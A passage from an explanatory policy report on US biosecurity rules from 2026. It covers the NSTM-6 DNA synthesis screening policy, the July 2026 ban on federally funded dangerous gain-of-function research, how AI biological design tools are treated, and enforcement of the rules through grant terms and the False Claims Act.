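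The confusion became more serious as 13 October 2026 approached, when the framework's screening window was to shrink from 200 nucleotides to 50. Suppliers were also to start looking for any sequence known to contribute to disease or toxicity, including those from organisms that no federal list covers. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, describes this as a change from screening for resemblance to screening for function. Writing eleven days before the deadline, he treated it as real and complained that the government had not issued the guidance it had promised. The replacement policy appeared 23 days after the deadline, so the framework's hardest technical requirement was in effect for about three weeks, if at all, and suppliers had no official instructions for meeting it.

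In a letter of 24 June 2026, Senator Ossoff asked OSTP whether it was considering tighter rules on the trade in nucleic acids and what further legal authority it needed from Congress (Office of Senator Ossoff, 2026). FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) introduces an open letter from the same month, in which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined American DNA manufacturers in asking for screening and recordkeeping to be required by law.

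### What the 2026 policy requires

The National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6) replaces the 2024 framework. Two detailed accounts of it appeared in November. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that also works on biological threats, published *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, and CITI Program, which trains research staff in compliance, published *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

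| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy (NSTM-6) |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers covered | Recipients of federal life-science funding | Recipients and subrecipients of federal life-science funding |
| How a supplier qualifies | It attests that it follows the framework | It meets federal requirements and appears on a public list |
| Screening software | The supplier's choice | A screener that NIST has verified |
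| Length at which screening applies | 200 nucleotides, falling to 50 on 13 October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
| Who decides what counts as a sequence of concern | The supplier, applying the framework's definition | NIST, which maintains a list and an algorithm |
| Reports | The supplier reports suspicious orders | The screener reports flagged orders directly; the supplier reports concerns it can't resolve |
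| Records | Required | Required for at least eight years |
| Benchtop machines | The maker checks buyers, tracks transfers and controls the supply of chemicals | The machine must also refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised |

Once the purchasing rules take effect, anyone who receives federal life-science funding, directly or through another recipient, must buy synthetic nucleic acids and benchtop synthesisers from an Adherent Supplier, the policy's term for a certified seller. HHS and the Department of Agriculture will publish a list of these suppliers. Under CITI Program's wording, the duty applies to the recipient rather than to specific funds, so a university laboratory probably could not avoid it by paying for an order with a private donation.

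To become an Adherent Supplier, a company must submit applicable orders of 50 nucleotides or more to a screener that NIST has verified. It must also run know-your-customer checks to establish who is ordering, and keep the screening records and its exchanges with customers for at least eight years. Manufacturers, resellers and other vendors can meet these requirements jointly. For example, a reseller that never handles the raw sequence might rely on the manufacturer's screening and do the customer checks itself.

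The most important change is the separation between supplier and screener. Under the framework, a supplier chose its own software and vouched for the result. Now NIST will write the standard, check each screener against it, and test both screeners and suppliers with simulated attacks. A supplier can no longer save money by choosing software that rarely flags anything. Because NIST controls the list and algorithm, suppliers should also disagree less about whether a sequence is dangerous. A customer could otherwise exploit those disagreements by trying one supplier after another.

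The framework already required suppliers to report suspicious orders, but each supplier decided what was suspicious, and reporting a paying customer is awkward. Under the new policy, the verified screener also reports flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). The supplier follows up with the customer and reports any remaining concern. NIST will standardise the procedures and time limits.

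Investigators could use eight years of records after an outbreak or an arrest to find out who bought what and whether several innocent-looking purchases were related, but the records won't stop a first order.

The benchtop controls deal with buyers who might print their own DNA instead of ordering it. A new machine must receive approval from a verified screener before it runs each job. The policy allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. Some exception was probably unavoidable, since a laboratory may lose its internet connection during urgent work, but the strength of the control will depend on how narrow NIST makes the exception.

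These duties take effect in phases over 340 days, the last on about 11 October 2027. NIST must first create the test that verifies screeners, because suppliers need a verified screener to qualify. HHS can then list the qualified suppliers, and only after that does it make sense to limit laboratories to buying from them. Until the policy is fully in effect, the parts of HHS's 2023 guidance that it will supersede remain as advice.

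A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose federal funding and may face liability for fraud. The Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress (quoted in 王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of a report in *Science*).

### One gene, two buyers

Suppose that in November 2027 a university laboratory with a federal grant wants to order the gene for green fluorescent protein, one of the most routine purchases in biology.

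1. The laboratory manager looks for a supplier on the HHS list. A well-organised university will have built the list into its purchasing system, so that staff can't easily order from anyone else.
2. The supplier verifies the customer. For a returning customer at a known university this should take little effort.
3. At 717 nucleotides the order is well over the limit of 50, so the supplier submits it to a verified screener. The gene comes from a jellyfish and has no known role in disease, so the screener should clear it.
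4. The supplier makes the DNA, ships it, and keeps the records until at least November 2035.

The researcher may notice only a few more questions when opening an account. If the laboratory has a new benchtop machine, the machine sends the sequence to a screener and starts the job when it receives permission.

Suppose the same laboratory develops vaccines and orders a gene from a dangerous virus. The screener flags the order and reports it to the federal authorities. The supplier asks what the gene is for and may want evidence that the university has approved the project. If the answers are satisfactory, the supplier can fill the order. If they aren't, it reports its remaining concerns. Plenty of legitimate research will trigger this process, so a flag can't be treated as an accusation. Whether scientists find the process tolerable will depend on how quickly suppliers and officials clear honest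 customers.

A start-up funded entirely by private investors can order the jellyfish gene from any supplier. If it chooses a certified supplier that screens all its customers, its order goes through the same checks as the university's. But the supplier may not be required to screen the start-up's order. NTI says suppliers must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more, yet also says that a supplier with both covered and private customers doesn't have to screen the private ones. These statements are consistent if "every order" means every order from a covered buyer, which would also explain why CITI Program refers to "applicable orders".

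The start-up could also use a supplier that sells only to private customers. That supplier needs no certification and could ship the DNA without checking the sequence or the buyer. This is harmless for the jellyfish gene, but the supplier could also ship the viral gene unchecked. If the start-up later wins a federal life-science grant, or becomes a subrecipient on a university's grant, it will have to buy from the list.

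### Buyers the policy doesn't cover

NTI considers the policy's main weakness to be that it doesn't cover private laboratories, companies or individuals. Agencies are asked to implement the policy in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but NTI regards this as an aspiration because there is no mechanism to enforce it. According to the policy's own preamble, responsible firms have had to compete with firms that skip safeguards.

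Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, hopes the policy will nevertheless lead companies to screen everyone. In 王's account, he calls it a worthwhile start that will make DNA harder to misuse, and says universal screening would hinder skilled individuals acting alone. His hope is reasonable for large suppliers, which serve both universities and drug companies and may find one procedure for all orders cheaper to run than two. It is much less reasonable for small suppliers with no university customers, which would take on a cost and get nothing for it. The bills before Congress that would cover every supplier are aimed at this group.

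The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio has set two goals against which the policy can be judged, in a post titled *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026). It wants more than 80 per cent of companies that provide synthetic DNA or benchtop machines to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and it wants 90 per cent of providers to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests. NIST's testing programme could help a great deal with the second goal, but the first depends on companies that the policy can only encourage to screen.

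Monrad and colleagues also want to make it hard for a bad actor to work out which providers might let an order through. The policy makes this more difficult because laboratories need a public list of certified suppliers to comply, and anyone can see who is missing from it. The list is an imperfect guide for attackers, since an uncertified company may still screen carefully. It would be much less useful to them if nearly every supplier were on it, which is another argument for wide coverage.

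### Machines already sold and suppliers abroad

The permission requirement for benchtop machines applies only to new equipment. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worries about the many machines already in laboratories, according to 王. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy old machines back, but doesn't require them to. A careful university might accept, but somebody who wanted an uncontrolled machine would keep it, so a voluntary scheme will mostly remove the machines that pose the least risk. Controlling the chemicals, as the 2024 framework did, is more promising because even an uncooperative owner eventually runs out of them.

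Gronvall also points out that the policy applies only inside the United States. ChinaTalk says about 34 per cent of the world's DNA synthesis providers are in China and warns that customers could order from more permissive countries. That figure counts companies, not the amount of DNA they sell, so it doesn't measure how much of the market is outside American rules.

The policy may reach some foreign suppliers through their customers, because a supplier that wants to sell to federally funded American laboratories must meet the American standard. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that access to the US market could spread screening through economic incentives where diplomacy might not. She also recommends alignment with international technical standards, so that suppliers would not need a different system for each country. Market access could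 work well as an incentive for exporters, but it gives none to a company that sells only in its home market. An attacker abroad could use that company without dealing with an American one.

### What screening can miss

Screening software is best at recognising sequences that resemble a known threat. Gammack warns that AI could redesign a harmful sequence to look unfamiliar but keep its function, or help someone divide a design into parts that each appear harmless. Esvelt also criticises the 50-nucleotide limit, and worries that an attacker could buy short pieces from several suppliers, none of which would see the whole design.

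A lower length limit would catch more, but it would also bring in a very large number of routine orders, because biologists use short pieces of DNA constantly and short sequences match by chance more often than long ones. Central reporting may help with divided orders, because officials could connect reports from different screeners, which no single supplier can do. It would help only if something in the individual orders was flagged.

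Software makers can fix some of the gaps once they know about them. In 2025, researchers found that AI-redesigned proteins could evade screening, but they tested this only on computers and did not show that the designs would be dangerous. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* reports that screening companies had released fixes before the study appeared. Its author reasonably concludes that passing a test is little evidence of how the same software will perform a year later, and that somebody has to pay for the updates.

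The policy does more than the framework did to keep screening up to date, because it requires NIST to maintain the list of sequences and keep testing the screeners. The review of the whole policy every four years would be far too slow by itself. NTI wants Congress to authorise NIST to test screeners against AI-designed sequences in particular.

Some routes to a dangerous pathogen don't involve ordering DNA. In 王's account, Gronvall notes that scientists have many ways to alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch. She considers screening necessary but one tool among several, and would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness. Her argument supports funding other measures as well, but it gives little reason to leave DNA orders unchecked, since screening costs little compared with a vaccine programme.

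### Can NIST do it in time?

Nearly every part of the new system depends on NIST. It must write the standards, verify the screeners, maintain the list and algorithm, set the conditions for offline machines, standardise the reports and run the tests, most of it within a year. The policy makes these duties "subject to the availability of funding", and Endy, quoted by 王, says it's uncertain whether the money will arrive. Esvelt expects a heavy additional workload for university staff who oversee biological safety.

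A shortage of money at NIST would do more harm here than in most federal programmes, because the other deadlines depend on its work. If NIST has verified no screeners by October 2027, no supplier can meet the requirements, and laboratories will have no one they can lawfully buy from under their grants. Agencies would almost certainly postpone the purchasing rule to prevent this. If NIST verifies only one or two screeners, the rule could start on time, but those firms might charge high prices or struggle with the volume of orders. NIST can build on existing test sequences for the software, but it has less to build on for customer checks and benchtop machines.

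## Which biological research do the directives restrict?

In addition to DNA screening, which controls what scientists can buy, the directives restrict what laboratory work they may do with federal money. In July 2026 the government went from reviewing the most dangerous experiments to refusing to fund them.

Concern about this research dates from 2012, when researchers published work in which they had made a deadly but poorly transmissible pathogen spread more easily, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. The government issued policies in 2012, 2014 and 2017, and OSTP combined them into a single policy in May 2024.

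### The 2024 policy

The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) covered two categories of legitimate research whose results someone could also use to cause harm.

Category 1 applied only to projects that used a listed agent. The list consisted mainly of pathogens and toxins that federal law already regulates and others that need high-containment laboratories. Such a project qualified if experts would expect it to produce at least one of nine results (such as easier transmission or resistance to treatment) and the institution or funding agency judged that the results could be misused to do serious harm with little or no modification.

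Category 2 was about pandemics and had no list of pathogens. It covered work on any pathogen likely to spread uncontrollably among people and make them seriously ill, including one that would gain these traits during the experiment. The work was of concern if it made a pathogen more transmissible or virulent in humans, made it better at evading human immunity, or used or re-created an extinct or already enhanced pathogen, such as the 1918 influenza virus.

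The scientist leading a project made the first assessment. A committee at the scientist's institution checked it, weighed the risks and benefits, and drafted a plan to reduce the risks. For Category 1, the funding agency then decided whether the experiment could proceed. For Category 2, the agency's parent department first convened a panel from several disciplines to advise the agency. For a project at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder of medical research, that department was HHS. In both categories, an agency could approve an experiment if it found the benefits justified the risks.

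The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and institutions had already prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May, Trump signed Order 14292, which directed OSTP to replace the policy.

### What Order 14292 paused

On 7 May 2025, NIH stopped accepting applications for dangerous gain-of-function research (NIH, *Implementation Update*, 2025). In June, it ended support for such research by foreign entities in countries of concern or countries with inadequate oversight. It suspended support for all other dangerous gain-of-function research until a new policy was in place, and refused to consider exceptions. Grantees had 12 days to search their projects for any such research that NIH had missed.

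The order's definition covered work that makes a disease-causing agent or toxin more harmful or more transmissible, seeks or achieves one of seven listed outcomes, and could have significant consequences for society. NIH staff disagreed about how to apply it. OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* reproduces an NIH post, which says that staff at the agency's infectious disease institute identified projects that might fit the definition, then removed some after assessing them. Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, made them submit the full list. The pause therefore included projects that might not have met the definition.

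NIH and other funders paused 40 projects in 2025, about half of them related to tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute. The 2024 policy had excluded the tuberculosis bacterium from its Category 1 list. Tuberculosis kills many people, but it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so it is unlikely to cause the kind of sudden pandemic that much of this policy was meant to prevent.

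### What the July 2026 policy bans

OSTP had until 2 September 2025 to replace the 2024 policy. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. It sorts research as follows.

| Research | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research | Banned |
| Potential dangerous gain-of-function research | Allowed after a review body checks that it doesn't meet the definition of the banned kind |
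| Any life-science research in a country of concern, or outside the United States by an institution or person of concern | Banned |
| Other research abroad that could threaten health or security, in a country with inadequate oversight | Allowed after an assessment of the threat and of the institution's ability to oversee the work |

Research is "dangerous" if it meets two conditions. First, it must seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving at least one of these outcomes:

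- making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms (hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of life's normal molecules);
- disrupting immunity or the effect of a vaccine;
- making the agent resist drugs or escape detection;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
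- re-creating an eradicated or extinct agent.

Second, the research must be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals, major losses in farm trade, or the release of hazardous information.

The second condition matters because the first is so broad. There is no longer a list of agents, and a biological agent can be any microbe, or part of one, capable of harming a living organism or spoiling food, water or equipment. Plenty of routine microbiology changes which hosts a microbe can infect, and only the requirement of serious consequences keeps that work from being banned.

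The boundary between banned and reviewable research is also unclear. Research is banned if it has a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome and reviewable if it "could potentially" have one, which the policy defines as a "non-trivial likelihood". The policy doesn't specify when a non-trivial risk becomes substantial. Researchers must also submit a risk mitigation plan for potential dangerous research, yet under the policy's definition, the plan is not a way to allow such research. Presumably the drafters wanted scientists to redesign the experiment until the danger is gone, but they didn't say so clearly.

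### Who decides?

The lead scientist must attest in writing whether a proposal meets either definition. If it might meet one, the scientist and an institutional committee of at least five experts prepare a risk-benefit analysis. A designated official at the institution also certifies the application.

If the agency still wants to fund the project, a single review body for the whole government reviews it. The body should make a recommendation within 90 days, or within 30 in an expedited review for emergencies and national security. The funding agency makes the final decision. The review body can also audit up to a quarter of the attestations in which scientists said their work was not dangerous.

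The funding agencies create this body and its members include officials, so it is not independent of the government, although the policy calls it "independent" and "third-party". It is still more independent than a committee inside the agency that wants to fund the project. The White House also gives final clearance to every agency's plan for carrying out the policy.

Agencies had until 18 October 2026 to set up the body. Their deadline for guidance is less clear, because one part of the policy gives them 120 days and another gives them 180. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses 120 days, which ended on 17 November. A week later, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes, still had the policy on its watchlist and listed no NIH guidance for it. It did list NIH's guidance on the DNA screening policy, which NIH issued eight days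 after that policy appeared.

The suspended laboratories cannot resume their projects until NIH has issued its guidance and the review body exists. Because of this delay, a project that the reviewers would clear immediately may already have lost more than a year.

### Foreign partners

The ban on working with countries and entities of concern applies regardless of the experiment's danger, so a survey of wild grasses in a listed country loses federal funding just as a virus experiment does. Four senior officials, including the director of national intelligence and the secretary of state, had 120 days to draw up the list and publish it "as appropriate". Huxiu expects the ban to include researchers in China.

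The ban covers individuals of concern only when the research takes place abroad, so it does not apply to a scientist from a listed country who works at an American university. Research in countries not on the list can continue, but if it could pose a threat, the funding agency must decide whether the foreign institution meets American safety standards. Those standards may be hard to meet for laboratories in poorer countries, where oversight may be weak and a new disease may first appear.

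### The line on computer work

The policy applies to proposals that include plans to create or modify an agent that would meet either gain-of-function definition, even when the agent came out of computational (*in silico*) work. But "purely computational" research, including software that designs new biological agents, "is not prohibited by this policy unless it involves an entity of concern".

This means the prohibition begins at physical creation. A virus is subject to the same rules whether a person or a model designed it, which is sensible because its origin doesn't affect what it can do to a patient. Research that isn't prohibited can still be subject to requirements. Institutions that receive federal life-science money must evaluate all their life-science research, which the policy defines to include bioinformatics, the analysis of biological data by computer. A team building a design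 tool with a federal grant must therefore complete the attestation.

The 2024 policy also left computational work to voluntary guidance. Van Andel Institute's *Dual Use Research of Concern* (2025), an American research institute's internal rules, notes that the government encouraged institutions to oversee such work themselves. The 2026 policy doesn't repeat that encouragement. Instead, OSTP will convene the monitoring group on AI and biology, which has no stated power to stop anything.

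Three harmless cases show how the line works. Suppose an American university team has a federal grant to design bacteriophages.

The team trains a model on published phage genomes. The policy permits this because the work is purely computational, regardless of the model's size or training data. But if a laboratory in a country of concern does part of the training, federal money can't support that work.

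**Publishing the weights.** The team then posts the model's weights publicly online. The policy doesn't mention weights, and the most natural reading is that releasing them is still computational work. A download by someone in a country of concern probably doesn't by itself make the university's project research "involving" an entity of concern, because the policy defines such research by where it takes place and who conducts it. Export controls still apply separately. It would help if agencies settled this in their guidance, because a team that misreads the policy can't take the weights back.

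**Making a design.** Finally, the team orders DNA for one of the model's phages and grows it in laboratory bacteria. The policy now applies to the physical work. A phage can kill bacteria, which are living organisms, so it arguably counts as a biological agent, and a new design might infect bacteria that its natural relatives can't. But a phage that kills a harmless laboratory strain is very unlikely to have serious consequences for society, so the lead scientist can attest to that and proceed.

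The last case would be harder with a less familiar organism. Reviewers would have to predict the properties of something that may have no close natural relative, and the best evidence would come from making it. Separating design from construction also leaves a way around the policy. The university can publish a design that it is not allowed to build, and a private laboratory with no federal funding can build it. The policy only "strongly encourages" such a laboratory to adopt equivalent oversight, and warns that not doing so may affect its eligibility for funding later.

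### The 10^23 threshold

Order 14110 had required companies to report on any model trained mainly on biological sequence data using more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the threshold for other models.

Evo 2, a design tool whose developers were led by the non-profit Arc Institute, shows which models the threshold would have caught. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters and trained on about 9.3 trillion tokens, each token being one nucleotide. At six operations per parameter per token, that comes to:

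6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 operations

This is about 22 times the biological threshold and close to Hopkins's figure. A smaller version, with 7 billion parameters and trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, comes to 1.01 × 10^23. That is too close to the threshold for this rough formula to show whether the model exceeded it, so a developer would have had to count the operations properly.

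The earlier Evo 1 also had about 7 billion parameters but trained on only some 300 billion tokens, which took roughly 1.3 × 10^22 operations. It would have fallen well below the threshold, although King and colleagues used it along with Evo 2 in the project that produced working phages. The threshold also did not depend on what the training data contained. Evo 2's developers left out viruses that infect animals and plants as a precaution, but this would not have changed the operation count.

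Evo 2 appeared in February 2025, a month after Trump revoked the order, so no company had to report it. Nothing equivalent has replaced the reporting threshold. Order 14409 concerns hacking skills, CAISI's tests are voluntary and focus on frontier models, and OSTP's group only monitors. The Congressional Research Service reports that no federal law gives the government broad regulatory authority over the use of AI in biology.

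### Do broad limits harm vaccine and surveillance research?

Many microbiologists think the July policy will stop work that protects people. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) argues that the policy's broad definitions and high penalties will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks, and that the difference between dangerous and potentially dangerous research is unclear (ASM (2026)). NTI's *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise* warned in 2025 that the poorly defined pause could halt large areas of research. Gronvall, the Johns Hopkins biosecurity expert, thinks the July policy is meant to "put a chill" on all infectious disease research, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

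Vaccine research is vulnerable to the restrictions because scientists often have to study the changes that the policy lists. They may test which mutations let a virus escape a vaccine, to find out whether the vaccine will keep working. They may also examine what would allow an animal virus to infect human cells, to judge whether it threatens people. Huxiu reports that the paused work even included antibody studies with no direct connection to a pathogen.

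Supporters can reply that the policy expressly permits the development of essential medical products and countermeasures and, in a footnote, directs reviewers to weigh their benefits. The ban also applies only to research that threatens serious consequences. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, argues that some categories of research are too risky to pursue, according to Nextgov. That argument is strongest for experiments that could start a pandemic, since people around the world would bear the risk of an accident without having agreed to it. Dropping the list of agents also has an advantage, because a list can't include a pathogen that nobody has discovered or made yet.

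These replies answer the claim that the policy bans vaccine research, but not the claim that it will discourage such research. Most scientists would abandon a borderline project rather than risk losing funding for years by misjudging a vague definition. Even Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, says the ways agencies could apply the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive" (quoted by the Society of Environmental Journalists). Worked examples in the agencies' guidance, starting with the tuberculosis projects, would help more than another general assurance.

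For disease surveillance, the rules on foreign partners probably matter more than the gain-of-function ban. Collecting a natural virus and sequencing its genome doesn't enhance it, so the ban doesn't cover that work. But federal money can't support it in a country of concern, even if an outbreak starts there, so American scientists may learn about a dangerous new strain later than they otherwise would. The administration argues that the United States shouldn't pay for research it can't supervise, and the unresolved dispute over whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory in Wuhan has strengthened that view.

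### Is it a mistake to leave design tools uncovered?

Other critics think the policy restricts too little. At a 2025 National Academies workshop, several participants described how computational models could enable capabilities that match or exceed those the dual-use rules then covered. Norman and Bailey argued in *Nature* that dual-use policies should reflect the risks from AI while recognising the benefits of modifying viruses, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. Under the July policy, a grantee can publish a tool that designs thousands of worrying agents, even though making just one such agent may require months of review.

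The main argument against restricting design software is that a design harms nobody until somebody builds it, and most designs fail. DNA screening and the laboratory rules apply at the building stage. Restrictions on software would also affect many more people, since the same tools help to develop drugs and vaccines. Many participants at the National Academies workshop stressed that open sharing lets other scientists check results and speeds up work on countermeasures. According to the workshop's account, limits on sharing could undermine those benefits.

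This is a good argument against banning design tools or requiring a licence for each one. It is a less convincing reason to ask nothing of their developers, because both of the later checks depend mainly on federal funding, which someone who intends harm can avoid. If developers had to submit a short report before releasing the most capable tools, it would delay very little research and give OSTP's group something definite to monitor. Judging by Evo 1, a count of operations would be a poor way to choose those tools, so the government would also need to test what tools can do.

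## What happens to those who do not comply?

The biosecurity directives work mainly through federal funding, so the usual penalty for breaching them is losing that funding. Agencies and AI companies face different consequences, and in some cases none.

### Agencies and officials

Inside the government, a president enforces an order much as any employer would. White House staff can demand progress reports and press the head of an agency that falls behind. OMB has more leverage because it reviews agencies' budget requests and releases their appropriations in instalments. But the Impoundment Control Act of 1974 restricts its ability to withhold money that Congress has told an agency to spend.

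The last resort is dismissal. The president can remove a cabinet secretary or the director of OSTP at any time. Most career officials have more protection, and an agency can usually dismiss them only for misconduct or poor performance.

Missed deadlines don't seem to lead that far. OSTP delivered the research policy more than ten months late and the DNA policy fifteen months late, and it appears to have missed another deadline in the same order. The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), the text of Executive Order 14292, gave OSTP 180 days to implement a strategy for dangerous research that receives no federal money and to propose legislation for any powers it lacked. That period ended on 1 November 2025, but almost nine months later a footnote in the U.S. Government research policy still described such measures as something a working group would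 explore. Kratsios remained in charge of OSTP throughout. The president may have agreed to the delays, in which case nobody outside could hold him to the original dates.

Outsiders can rarely go to court over such failures. Order 14292 ends with the usual clause that it creates no enforceable right. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 lets people sue agencies, but the Supreme Court held in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004) that a judge can compel only a specific action that the law requires. A presidential deadline with that closing clause seldom qualifies. A lawsuit has better prospects when Congress has enacted the same duty, as it did with inventories of government AI. In either case, the plaintiff must also have suffered a concrete injury, and wanting a strategy to exist does not count.

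### The enforcement terms in grants

Researchers and universities have much more to lose. Section 7 of Order 14292 tells agencies to put four terms into every life-science research contract and grant:

- The recipient agrees that its compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay.
- The recipient certifies that it does not conduct or fund dangerous gain-of-function research, or risky research abroad, in breach of the order.
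- A violation by one researcher may count as a violation by the researcher's employer.
- A violator may lose its current funding immediately and become ineligible for federal life-science grants for up to five years.

The July 2026 research policy gives agencies until 16 January 2027 to include its version of these terms in all life-science awards. That version omits the general certification, but each application still needs its own attestation and certification. NTI reports that the November 2026 DNA screening policy has the same main penalties, including the one that holds an institution responsible for a single researcher's noncompliance.

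The research policy's penalties cover "oversight, tracking, and reporting obligations" as well as dangerous experiments, so a university could lose funding for failing to submit its annual report on privately funded work. A scientist whose project unexpectedly becomes dangerous must stop immediately and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. Failure "to recognize and report" the danger can lead to the same loss of funding, and the policy doesn't limit this to deliberate concealment, so an honest misjudgement could also be penalised. This helps explain why scientists are so worried about the vague definitions.

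Agencies still have discretion over how severe to be, because the terms state only what "may" happen, but existing law limits that discretion. General federal grant rules let a recipient object when an agency acts against it for noncompliance. Under the government's exclusion rules, a ban on receiving federal awards should generally last no more than three years, although officials can impose a longer one if circumstances warrant. An agency that cut off a university overnight for five years would probably have to defend both the speed and the length.

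Each year, the government's review body can audit at most a quarter of the statements that a project is not dangerous, so random audits would miss most false ones. Colleagues in the same laboratory are best placed to notice a false statement, and the False Claims Act gives them a financial reason to report it.

### How the False Claims Act works

Congress passed the False Claims Act in 1863 to punish suppliers who cheated the Union Army. The Justice Department now uses it against many kinds of fraud on the government, including research grant fraud. If a scientist falsely attests that a project isn't dangerous gain-of-function research, a case under the Act would have to establish several things to succeed.

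Each request for payment under the grant is a claim under the False Claims Act. A claim can be false because it rests on a false certification, even if the university spent every dollar on the research it described. The Act also covers anyone who causes another person to submit a false claim, so a DNA supplier that lied about its screening might be liable even though the laboratory made the claim.

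A defendant is liable under the False Claims Act only if they knew the claim was false, deliberately avoided finding out, or recklessly disregarded the truth. The government needn't prove intent to defraud. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), the Supreme Court held that the defendant's actual beliefs matter, so a scientist who thought the work was covered can't escape liability because a lawyer later finds a reading of the definition that excludes it. A scientist who made an honest mistake is not liable under the Act, but the agency may still withdraw the grant.

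The falsehood must be **material**, meaning capable of influencing the government's decision to pay. The leading case, *Universal Health Services v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016), began after a teenager died following treatment at a Massachusetts mental health clinic. Her parents discovered that the clinic had billed Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, for the services of many staff who lacked the required qualifications. The Supreme Court unanimously held that a claim can be misleading if it leaves out such violations, but called the test of materiality "demanding". A violation isn't material merely because the government calls the rule a condition of payment, and if officials kept paying despite knowing about the violation, that is strong evidence that it wasn't material.

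The first term in Order 14292 requires the recipient to agree that compliance is material "in all respects", which is meant to settle the question of materiality in advance. After *Escobar*, that agreement would help the government's case but probably wouldn't decide it. A court would have little difficulty finding a banned experiment material, because the agency could not have funded the work had it known. It would be much harder to show that a late training record was material, even with that term in the grant.

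The defendant pays three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. In July 2025, the Justice Department adjusted that penalty to between $14,308 and $28,619.

Whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf under the False Claims Act and keep part of the proceeds, normally 15 to 25 per cent if the Justice Department takes over the case and 25 to 30 per cent if it doesn't. Legal 500's *Same Day, Same Message* (2026) describes a clinical laboratory that settled for about $13.0 million in November 2026, from which the whistleblowers will receive about $2.47 million, or 19 per cent. Whistleblowers cannot bring these suits against state universities that legally count as part of the state, because the Supreme Court held in 2000 that states are not "persons" under the Act.

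Universities have already paid large settlements under this law. In 2019, Duke University agreed to pay $112.5 million to settle claims that it had used falsified data in applications and reports for federal research grants. The case centred on one research technician's work. The whistleblower, a former colleague of the technician, received $33.75 million.

### One university's exposure

In a hypothetical case, a private university has a five-year grant of $500,000 a year. The lead scientist attests that the project isn't dangerous, knowing that it is. The university requests payment every quarter. A laboratory member reports the deception after three years, when the government has paid $1.5 million in 12 instalments.

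| Item | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Triple damages | 3 × $1.5 million | $4.5 million |
| Penalties | 12 × $14,308 to 12 × $28,619 | $171,696 to $343,428 |
| Total liability under the Act | | About $4.67 million to $4.84 million |
| Whistleblower's share of that total, if the Justice Department takes over | 15 to 25 per cent | About $0.7 million to $1.2 million |
| Rest of the grant | 2 × $500,000 | $1 million |
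| Five-year exclusion, if the university receives $100 million a year in federal life-science funding | 5 × $100 million | Up to $500 million |

This assumes that the government lost the whole $1.5 million. The university would say that it delivered real research for the money, but courts have often been unsympathetic to that argument. *United States ex rel. Feldman v. van Gorp* (2012) concerned a training grant at Cornell University's medical college. A federal appeals court upheld damages based on the full amount paid after the false statements, because the government hadn't received the programme it had chosen to fund.

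Many defendants settle for less than triple damages, and those who report their own violations early can pay even less. In October 2026 the Justice Department and HHS opened a six-month programme in which health-care businesses that do so repay 1.25 to 1.6 times a base amount, according to Duane Morris' *DOJ And HHS Introduce Pilot Program To Induce Voluntary Self-Disclosure* (2026). On a base of $1.5 million, that would be about $1.9 million to $2.4 million. But the programme covers payments from federal health-care programmes, not research grants. Our university would have to seek credit under older Justice Department policies, which Akin's *DOJ And HHS Launch Six-Month Healthcare FCA Self-Disclosure Pilot Program* (2026) describes as less transparent and less certain.

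The exclusion could cost over a hundred times as much as the False Claims Act judgment, and it would also affect hundreds of researchers who had nothing to do with the project. The threat is frightening, but perhaps not very credible against a major university, because the government would lose the medical research it was paying for. An agency would more likely exclude the scientist, end the grant and demand closer supervision. A small biotechnology company has much less of this protection.

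### How far can the government use funding?

Recent court decisions have made it easier for agencies to cut off money quickly, but have not allowed them to do so for any reason they choose.

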